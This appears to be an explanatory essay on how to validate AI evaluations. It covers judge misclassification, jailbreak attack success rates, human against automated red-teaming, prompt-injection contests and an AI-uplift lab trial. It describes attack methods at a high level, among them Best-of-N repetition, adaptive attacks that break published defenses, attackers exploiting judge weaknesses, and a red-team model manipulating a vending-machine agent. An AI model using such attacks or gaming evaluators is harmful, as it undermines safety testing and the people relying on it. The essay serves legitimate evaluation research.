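| Safe replies flagged, as a share of all replies | 5% | 9% | |
| Rate the grader reports | 45% | 17% | 28 points |
| Signed error | −5 points | +7 points | −12 points |

The signed errors differ even though the error rates are the same, because condition 1 has more unsafe replies to miss and condition 2 has more safe replies to flag wrongly. When both error rates are the same across conditions, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *α* − *β*, which is called *Youden's index*. Here the reported difference is 40 × 0.7 = 28.

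*Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) found that when error rates are the same in both groups, the reported difference is never larger than the true one, apart from sampling error. It also has the right sign as long as the false-positive and false-negative rates are both below 50%. A researcher might therefore miss a real difference but wouldn't invent one. These guarantees no longer hold if the error rates differ between the groups.

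### Unequal error rates can reverse it

An updated model could be more dangerous than the version it replaces. Its unsafe replies could also be more polished, so that the grader misses more of them, and its safe replies could contain fewer alarming words, so that the grader wrongly flags fewer of them. These are invented counts for 1,000 replies from each version.

| | Old version | New version |
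|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 100 | 150 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 90 | 75 |
| Safe but flagged | 90 | 17 |
| Total flagged | 180 | 92 |
| Labels that are correct | 900 | 908 |

The unsafe rate rises by 5 points, but the grader's labels show a fall of 8.8 points because its errors are mostly false alarms on the old version and mostly misses on the new one. Checking its accuracy separately for each version wouldn't reveal the problem, since its accuracy is about 90% on both.

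Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits such a result into two parts:

reported difference = true difference × (1 − *α* − *β*) + *δ*.

Here *α* and *β* are the grader's error rates on the old version, and *δ* is how much the change in those error rates shifts the new version's reported rate. The grader flagged 9.2% of the new version's replies but would have flagged 22% with its old error rates, so *δ* is −12.8 points. The first term is 5 × 0.8 = 4 points, and the two terms add up to −8.8 points.

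The first part shrinks as the true difference shrinks, but *δ* does not necessarily shrink with it. Comparisons between similar versions are therefore the most easily distorted, and developers make many of them.

A gap in false-positive rates between the two groups usually biases the comparison more than a gap in false-negative rates. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions* (Goldberg, 1975) found that the false-positive gap caused most of the bias at realistic error levels. Its share should be even larger when the behavior is rare. If 5% of replies are unsafe in both conditions, a one-point gap in false-positive rates shifts the measured difference by 0.95 points, while a one-point gap in false-negative rates shifts it by only 0.05.

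### A test with films and cities that don't exist

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) looked for this problem in a study of how pressure affects what models make up. Six models answered 180 questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions, such as a neutral request to reconsider or a confident claim that the thing exists. An automatic pipeline marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim about the invented thing, using fixed rules for clear cases and an LLM judge for ambiguous ones. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, which didn't see the pipeline's labels.

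In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the pipeline had an F1 score of 0.916. The formula for this combination of precision and sensitivity is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The pipeline had 120, 18 and 4. F1 ignores true negatives, so it can't show the false-positive rate, and pooling the replies hides any variation between prompts.

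| Prompt condition | False positives | False-positive rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | +14.6 points |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | +2.1 |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | −4.2 |

If these measured error rates are accurate, they would inflate the difference between the first and last conditions by almost 19 points. But the counts are very small, and the differences between the false-positive rates could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Crayton estimates that, to detect a 10-point gap reliably, each condition would need about 292 replies that the reference model labels as making no unsupported claim.

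Crayton then tested the contrasts directly. For 300 combinations of model and question, the pipeline, the reference model and a second reference model, MiniMax M3, labeled the replies to the same four follow-up prompts. All figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Contrast | Pipeline | Reference model | Pipeline's error | Second reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +7.0 (1.3 to 12.8) | +2.3 |
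| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +4.3 (0.3 to 8.5) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus Existence × Directness | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | +0.3 (−3.3 to 4.0) | −19.0 |

The Certainty-only prompt expresses confidence in the model's knowledge without saying that the thing exists. A researcher using only the pipeline would have reported that this prompt makes models invent noticeably more, but the reference labels don't establish any increase. Equal error rates on the two prompts would have shrunk the measured difference between them, so the overstatement is some evidence that the pipeline's error rates differed.

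The other two contrasts kept their direction. Whether the pipeline overstated the second one depends on which reference model is right, because the pipeline's estimate is within a point of MiniMax M3's.

No human labeled any of these replies, which is the study's main weakness. The two reference models disagreed on less than 5% of the labels, but they could both make the same mistakes. Crayton says all the conclusions depend on the main reference model.

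### Style and length

A judge's error rates can differ between conditions because irrelevant features of the text affect its verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite the same replies in different styles, then tested judges built to detect harmful content on them. When the replies read like a story, the false-negative rate rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench judge, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.12 for WildGuard. The style had almost no effect on human judgments. Suppose two models each give unsafe replies half the time, and one of them tends to write stories. An increase of 0.24 in the false-negative rate would by itself make that model look 12 percentage points safer.

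The direction of the error can depend on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other models preferred answers padded with filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. If an update makes a model wordier, one judge might exaggerate the improvement while another hides it. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no preference for length in any of them, although it used only one set of instructions and warns against generalizing.

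### More convincing failures

Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Li had three LLM judges read patches that 35 coding agents had written for the same 250 SWE-bench Verified problems, and compared the judges' verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests. The more problems an agent solved, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches. This held even when its failed patches were compared with other agents' failed patches for the same problem, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents at rates 21 to 26 percentage points higher than those from the other half.

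Such errors make upgrades look better than they are. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, giving 60 comparisons across the three judges. In eight of them, the judge's scores showed a significant improvement that the tests didn't confirm. One change to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its test score by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to 4.4), but its scores from two judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. The same judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.79.

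The tests can be wrong too. If they wrongly failed more of the stronger agents' patches, the judges would only appear to make more mistakes on those patches. Li checked this with another language model, which was given the official fixes but not the test results. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the patches that had failed them but that most judges had accepted, and this rate was no higher for strong agents than for weak ones. This makes test errors a less likely explanation, though engineers haven't yet reviewed the patches.

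Li also found a clear reversal on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark's own measure, which checks whether the database ends up in the right state. GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. The reversal was partly due to a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it much less often. When GPT-6 Sol rejected successful conversations, it cited the rule in 32% of the rejections for Claude and none for GPT-4o.

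The judge may not have been wrong here. It was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy, and the database check does not test that rule. The two methods measure different quantities, and a difference in the agents' habits was enough to change which agent scored better.

### Preference for a judge's own family

A judge may favor answers from itself or from related models, which would distort any comparison between its own developer's model and a competitor's. This bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses scores from a third party as a measure of quality, then estimates how much higher a judge scores its own answers, and those of related models, than their quality would predict.

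*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple measure of judges' bias toward their own model family can mislead. Models from four families chose between pairs of answers, and no model judged its own answers. The simple measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, and here it mostly reflected which family wrote better answers. By that measure, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support a family's answers got from its own judge with the support they got from the other judges. All four families then showed a preference, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

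The judges' preference for their own family's answers remained after adjustment for human opinions of the answers, although the two human annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. The preference may come largely from familiarity, because judges found their own family's text easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. These models are fairly old, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same tendency in a more recent study of medical answers. Eight models ranked answers from the whole group, and they placed their own an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

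Other studies found little or no bias among judges toward their own model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of such leniency. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from the judges' scores for the same answers and found no detectable preference in any of three families. Li's results for web agents were mixed, and a Llama judge was harsher on Llama's failures. The two studies with consistent effects asked judges to rank or choose between answers, which may bring out preferences that have less influence when a judge scores one answer at a time against a fixed standard. That can't be the whole explanation, because Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work that found family bias in individual scores too. Because the results vary, a developer that uses its own model as a judge should check it for family bias on the comparison in question.

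### Validating a difference

The first requirement is that the two conditions measure the same thing. One of Crayton's prompts, Existence, allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so an invented detail could be a reasonable response. Crayton set aside a comparison that used this prompt because better labels can't fix this problem.

The reference labels then have to cover both conditions, such as the old and new versions of a model, preferably for the same questions. When Li corrected the new version's score using the old version's error rates, the comparison got worse in 59 of 60 cases. The labeled replies should also be a random or balanced sample of the study's replies. Crayton's pipeline had an F1 of 0.916 on the balanced sample but 0.669 on one chosen to contain difficult cases. A difficult sample is useful for finding mistakes but not for estimating how often they occur in the study.

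The validation should report false positives and false negatives separately for each condition. If a second judge handles the difficult replies, the validation should also report how many replies went to that judge in each condition, because a prompt that produces more ambiguous replies can change the grader's overall error rate even if neither judge changes.

The most important result is the difference between the grader's contrast and the reference contrast on the same cases, reported with an interval. The equivalence test also applies here, with a margin chosen in advance, and it can require many labels. Crayton's 300 matched cases gave an interval of nearly 6 points either way for the Certainty-only contrast, so narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 2,500 matched cases, or 5,000 labels. A smaller sample may be enough to confirm the direction of a large effect.

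The reference labels can also have errors that differ between conditions. Human reviewers, for instance, might also find a fluent model's mistakes harder to spot. Crayton calculated that if the reference rate in each condition could be wrong by 5 points in either direction, only the largest of the three contrasts would be certain to keep its sign.

Researchers can also calculate how large the errors would have to be to overturn a result. *RAW* (2026), a study of how people react when a chatbot refuses a request, did this for the LLM judge that identified the refusals. Reversing the sign of any of its seven significant results would have required 24% to 51% of the refusal labels to be false positives, even under worst-case assumptions about the mislabeled conversations. That was 2.1 to 7.6 times the disagreement it observed over those labels. Such a calculation can show which contrasts most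 need expert labels, though it can't prove that a result is right.

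## Attack success rates: automated judges and attackers against people

An *attack success rate* is how often attempts to get harmful output from a model succeed, according to a judge. An attacker writes prompts that might get past the model's safeguards, and the judge decides whether each reply is harmful. Either can be a person or software. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a small language model wrote the attacks, and automated judges and detectors scored the results. The researchers would have preferred human judges, but only a specialist could tell whether some kinds of output were really harmful.

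An automated judge that flags harmless replies makes the attack success rate too high, while an automated attacker that tries few kinds of attack makes it too low. These errors can cancel, so a plausible rate doesn't show that either the judge or the attacker works well. Researchers need to compare each one separately with people.

### Checking the judges

HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, includes its own judge, a Llama 2 model trained to recognize replies that do what the request asked. StrongREJECT, released at about the same time in 2024, scores replies from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to someone with harmful aims. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. StrongREJECT's designers worried about "empty" jailbreaks, which make the model sound cooperative without producing anything useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty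 Jailbreaks* (2024) compares StrongREJECT and seven other judges with five human labelers, who rated four models' replies to 60 requests. The requests were made using 17 jailbreaks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, from March 2026, reports a much larger audit. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B. They used five types of attack. The simplest repeated the original request many times. Others varied its spelling at random, searched for text to add to it, or had a second model rewrite it. People then labeled 6,642 of the outputs on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. (One passage gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642.)

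The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges on 2,746 of the outputs: the HarmBench judge, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The sample had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs from each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy that the study gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. When the attack was just the original request, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

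A stricter or looser threshold wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful output above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

Taking a vote among the judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Three judges with overall accuracies between 51% and 59% correctly judged only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, their accuracy on these outputs would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

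Errors in the human labels probably can't explain such poor results. The researchers rechecked 90 labels from the outside company that supplied most of them, and agreed with 95% on whether the output was harmful. If 5% of all harmful outputs and 5% of all harmless ones were mislabeled, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced sample.

### Which outputs the people saw

The study's main claim is that judges of adversarial attacks do only slightly better than chance. But people labeled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already scored above 0.5, which excluded the easiest cases. The researchers limited the labeling this way because most attacks fail, and labeling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget without revealing many mistakes.

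Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs. Of these, 9,000 are plain refusals that every judge recognizes, and StrongREJECT flags the other 1,000. A second judge that is right about half of the flagged outputs has an accuracy of 95% overall but 50% on the flagged ones. A study that labeled only the flagged outputs would report 50%.

Universities have a similar problem when they find that entrance exam scores barely predict the grades of admitted students, who all scored high and so differ little in their scores. If the other judges respond to the same features as StrongREJECT, such as alarming words or the absence of an apology, they will also have trouble telling apart outputs that all have those features.

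The flagged outputs still matter a great deal because a researcher using StrongREJECT would count them as successes. Good performance on refusals doesn't help if half of the claimed successes are false. But a researcher using the HarmBench judge would count the outputs that judge flagged, which are a different set, so the audit doesn't directly show how often the other judges' own flags are wrong in normal use.

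StrongREJECT's false-negative rate is also unknown, because no person saw the outputs it scored low. The false-negative rates for the other four judges apply only to outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged.

Four specialized judges from 2024 could barely separate harmful from harmless outputs among those that a fifth judge had flagged. This does not show that judges in general do no better than chance. The study left out proprietary models, so it offers no evidence on whether the leading models of 2026 would be better judges.

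The study's figures for how many flagged outputs were harmful also conflict. It lists 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages are probably swapped, because the study also reports that the number of outputs falls at each step from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant). In that case, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. If the counts are swapped instead, about one in five were. The labels are public, so anyone who wants to cite either figure can count the labels first.

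*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges with human labels and breaks the results down by error type and attack family rather than relying on a single accuracy figure.

### Correcting for false alarms

The audit tries to correct inflated success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. If a judge flags 20% of outputs and 60% of its flags are right, the corrected rate is 12%. But this leaves out harmful outputs that the judge didn't flag. If *q* is the share of outputs that the judge flags and *m* is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful, then

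true rate = *q* × precision + (1 − *q*) × *m*.

The audit's correction keeps only the first term, so it leaves out harmful outputs that weren't flagged. In the example, if 5% of the unflagged outputs are harmful, they add 0.8 × 5% = 4 points, and the true rate is 16%. The uncorrected rate of 20% would then be 4 points too high, and the corrected rate of 12% would be 4 points too low.

Having people also label a random sample of unflagged outputs would fix this. If they find nothing harmful among 300, *m* is probably below 1%, which would make the missing term in this example at most 0.8 points. This would cost far less than labeling every refusal.

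Researchers usually count successes by request, so a request that an attack tries many times counts as broken if any attempt works. Suppose 22% of the judge's flags are right. A request with one flagged output has a 22% chance of being truly broken, but a request with ten has a chance of 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%, if the judge's mistakes are independent. Multiplying by precision would then correct far too much. The audit recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. This works less well if the judge misreads the same kind of reply every time, because all ten flags may then come from the same mistake.

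### How repeated attempts collect a judge's mistakes

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a very misleading success rate if the attacker makes enough attempts. Suppose its false-positive rate is 1% and a model gives only harmless replies. With one attempt per request, the judge will report a success rate of about 1%. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success on a given request is

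1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The model would seem to fail on most requests without having produced anything harmful.

Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. At 10,000 attempts, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 is enough to give the same 63% chance of at least one false positive. Over 100 requests and four models, the attack could produce up to four million outputs, and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would then produce 4,000 false alarms. This may be why so many of the flagged outputs seem to have been harmless. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction for precision and the lowest after it.

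The 63% figure holds only if the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across requests. If a judge always misclassifies replies to 1% of requests and never misclassifies the rest, it will report false successes on 1% of requests however many attempts the attacker makes. Real judges are probably somewhere in between, so researchers need to measure the effect instead of calculating it from an average error rate.

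The same thing happens when an attacker keeps the output with the highest score. A judge's score is the output's actual harmfulness plus some error. Thousands of replies from a well-defended model may all be about equally harmless, so most of the variation in their scores is error, and the highest-scoring output is the one whose score most overestimates its harm. This error tends to grow as the attacker searches through more outputs.

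Some attackers also learn from the judge's scores, which makes the problem worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker meant to make a model say a particular phrase. The attacker raised its score by repeating the phrase over and over, because language models tend to continue repetition. The higher score gave no information about the defense being tested. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

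OpenAI's engineers ran into the same problem while developing GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. In an example from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the target was told not to use emojis or symbols, and a program checked whether it obeyed. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often used ambiguous cases like this.

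Even with a perfect judge, the number of attempts can decide which attack looks best. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. Huang's method chose the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the rival got one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is more effective.

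Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone could go by sending 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each, at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same requests and model, most of the 17 published jailbreaks had success rates below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a new jailbreak should at least beat the plain request with the same number of attempts.

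Some of those 160 requests were not really harmful, and no judge of the replies can correct that. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven.

Real attackers can also try again, so it is reasonable to count a request as broken if one attempt in 100 works. But a real attacker has to recognize the useful reply among the other 99, so a test of repeated attempts should have a person check the output that the search selected. A second automated judge may not be enough. When Chouldechova and colleagues selected outputs with one judge and scored them with another, the success rate was only slightly lower than when one judge did both. The two judges had the same kind of training, so they may have shared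 many mistakes.

Human checking is practical at this stage because each request needs only one label, or a few if the first output is harmless. For 100 requests, that might be 100 to 300 labels, even if the search produced a million outputs. As a placebo test, the developer could also run the whole search on a collection of harmless outputs and count how many successes the judge reports.

### People against automated attackers

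*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the same defenses against experienced human red-teamers and six automated attacks, using 240 requests from HarmBench. Each defense was a way of training Llama 3 8B to resist jailbreaks. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) quotes the success rates for three of the defenses. For the automated rate, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks worked.

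| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 43.4 points |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 65.4 points |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 19.6 points |

The automated attacks ranked these defenses in the same order as people did, but their success rates were poor estimates of both people's success rates and the differences between defenses. RR and LAT held up almost equally well against automated attacks, but people's success rate was 24 percentage points higher against LAT than against RR. People broke a fourth defense, CYGNET, 70% of the time, while automated attacks had a 0% success rate in its developers' own tests. These two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tests used different setups.

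Up to three human attackers worked on each request for up to 30 minutes each, and successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense. To limit false successes, another person reviewed each claimed success, and then GPT-4o checked it. The automated attacks ran with their default settings, and their successes also had to pass GPT-4o and a human reviewer.

It isn't clear how much of the gap came from the attackers being human. People could hold a conversation with the model, and about 92% of their successes took more than one message, while the automated attacks could send only one. Li and colleagues left out the automated method most similar to the human attacks because its code wasn't available yet. But two of the automated attacks could use the model's internal calculations, which the people couldn't see. The human and automated attacks differed in skills, time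 and access, and the researchers urge caution about comparing their success rates.

Human red-teamers also attacked a model that had been through "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They recovered answers to about 11 more of the 43 test questions than the six automated attacks combined. Their work took 240 hours, or more than five hours per question. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, so experts might have done better.

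#### Crowds and individuals

Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest in *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. The contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense, the researchers compared the participants with an automated search that tried up to 800 attacks on each combination. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, while the participants, taken together, succeeded on all of them.

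A crowd has a big advantage in a comparison like this. If 200 people each have an independent 2% chance of breaking a defense, there is a 98% chance that at least one will break it. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was also run only once on each combination. Its results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs would have done considerably better.

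Which comparison matters depends on the threat. A developer who releases a model to the public faces a crowd whose members can share whatever works, so the crowd's 100% success rate is more relevant than a typical participant's. A company deciding whether to hire one red-teamer or pay for more computing time needs the individual figures, but three people are too few to settle the question.

The success rate per submission in an open contest is a poor measure of how well a defense works. In one task targeting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier. More likely, the attackers in the two conditions differed in skill, or some resubmitted an attack that had already worked.

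#### Where automation did better

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from Crucible, a website where people try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The site verified success with a secret code that the user had to obtain, so judge errors don't affect these rates.

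Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. This gap is partly due to how the researchers classified sessions. They started by labeling those with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. Someone who tried five times and gave up would usually count as a manual failure, which makes manual attacks look less effective.

Users also chose whether to automate, so this comparison has LaLonde's selection problem. People who can write a program to attack a model may know more about attacking models in general. Selection can also make automation look worse, because someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program, and these easy successes are counted as manual. Mulla and colleagues found that automation did better on most of the individual challenges, so differences in difficulty between challenges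 can't explain the whole result. But they could not adjust for users' skill. Only 347 of the roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs involved any automation, and in more than half of those the user had also worked by hand.

GPT-Red provides stronger and more recent evidence for automation. OpenAI trained it by having it attack a range of models that were learning to resist it, using about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of training a GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues then tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did better still and substantially outperformed the contestants.

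The 2024 results are therefore out of date as a guide to what the best automated attackers can do, but people may still have something to add. GPT-Red attacked scenarios that somebody else had devised, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. It also had less training on long conversations and jailbreaks, where Li and colleagues found such a large human advantage.

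A fairer comparison would give automated and human attackers the same access, including the ability to hold a conversation, and have people score the outputs blind. Effort is the hardest thing to equalize, because an attempt takes a program almost no effort and may take a person ten minutes. Reporting how success rises with total spending, including the cost of developing the automated attacker, would help because the more successful side might depend on the budget.

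### Why a red team's result is only a lower bound

A model's vulnerability depends on the best attack available to the people who want to misuse it. A red team tries only some of the possible attacks. If *T* is the set of attacks it tries, *A* is the set of all attacks possible with the same access and resources, and *r*(*a*) is the true success rate of attack *a*, then

max *r*(*a*) over *T* ≤ max *r*(*a*) over *A*.

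The best attack a red team finds can be much weaker than the best one that exists. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defense and raised the success rate above 90% against most of the defenses. The success rate against one defense, MetaSecAlign, was 2% with a fixed list of attacks and 96% with an automated search. The 2% figure was a valid lower bound on the model's vulnerability but useless as an estimate of it.

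A lower bound also requires the successes to be real. If an automated judge flags harmless outputs, the measured rate can be higher than the true vulnerability. A weak automated attacker scored by an unreliable judge therefore gives neither a lower bound nor an upper one. Verifying the successes restores the lower bound, and a single verified success proves that a failure is possible. For example, no judge was needed to establish that GPT-Red had persuaded an AI system running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

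Failing to find an attack proves much less than finding one. Even after 300 independent failures, the chance of success per attempt could be as high as 1%, which is enough for a persistent attacker. That limit applies only to attacks like those the red team tried, so it doesn't cover a better attack that someone else might devise. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

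In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest, and none worked. (The grader reported one success, but a person checked it and found that it was a mistake.) However, people had written those attacks against earlier models, and similar fixed lists had made the 12 defenses look secure. In a more demanding test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks on GPT-5.6 for the same scenarios and succeeded less than 4% of the time. But GPT-5.6 had trained on other attacks by GPT-Red and may have become especially good at resisting its style. Human red-teamers who didn't know GPT-Red's methods, or an automated attacker from another company, would be a more independent check.

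## Benchmarks against randomized trials with people

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay published by METR, but it was unclear whether such a model would help a beginner in a real laboratory. A trial that summer tested this by giving 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

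### Two different quantities

In the earlier comparisons, the proxy and the gold standard mostly tried to measure the same thing, such as whether a reply was harmful. Here they have different estimands. A benchmark score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly by itself. Uplift concerns what people achieve. In terms of potential outcomes, with *Y*(1) as a person's result with AI and *Y*(0) as the result without it,

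uplift = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)],

where the average is over a stated group, such as beginners. Nobody should expect the two numbers to be equal. But people do use benchmark scores to judge how much help a model would give, so it matters whether a high score goes with a large uplift.

A model that scores well on a benchmark might not help people in a randomized trial. People without AI still have search engines and instructional videos, and if those provide the same information, even a perfect model adds nothing. Experts also write most benchmark questions, so the questions use the right technical terms and include the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

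Real projects also have many steps, and one hard step can keep the completion rate low even when AI helps with the others. Suppose beginners complete the three steps of a project 60%, 50% and 20% of the time, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, so 6% finish the project. If AI raises the first rate to 90%, still only 9% finish. A benchmark that covered only the first step would make the AI look far more useful than it is for the whole project.

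### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited the novices in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

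The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had equipment, materials and a goal for each task, but no instructions, so they had to work out which method to follow and which materials to request. The tasks used harmless materials and imitated parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main outcome, completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

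Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −9 to +6 points. This formula is rough when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues use a more suitable method and get −9.9 to +6.9.

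The published *P*-value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test of whether AI helped. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about 76% of the time. That isn't evidence that AI made no difference, because the interval includes both a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, and a loss of most of the successes. An equivalence test would succeed only with a margin above 8 percentage points, which is more than the internet-only group's entire success rate.

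The trial rules out a gain as large as the one the researchers had planned for, which was from a success rate of 18.8% without AI to 40.4% with it. But a smaller gain, such as a doubling of the 6.6% base rate, might matter a great deal in assessing the danger, and the trial was too small to detect one reliably. Using the same one-sided test, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling.

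The plan failed mainly because two of the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected.

| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

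With so few successes, luck strongly influenced the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the other group.

### Progress on single tasks

The results look better for AI when each task counts separately. Besides the core tasks, participants had to handle small volumes of liquid accurately and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. With AI, 82% managed the first and 10% the second, compared with 78% and 7% without it. Overall, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

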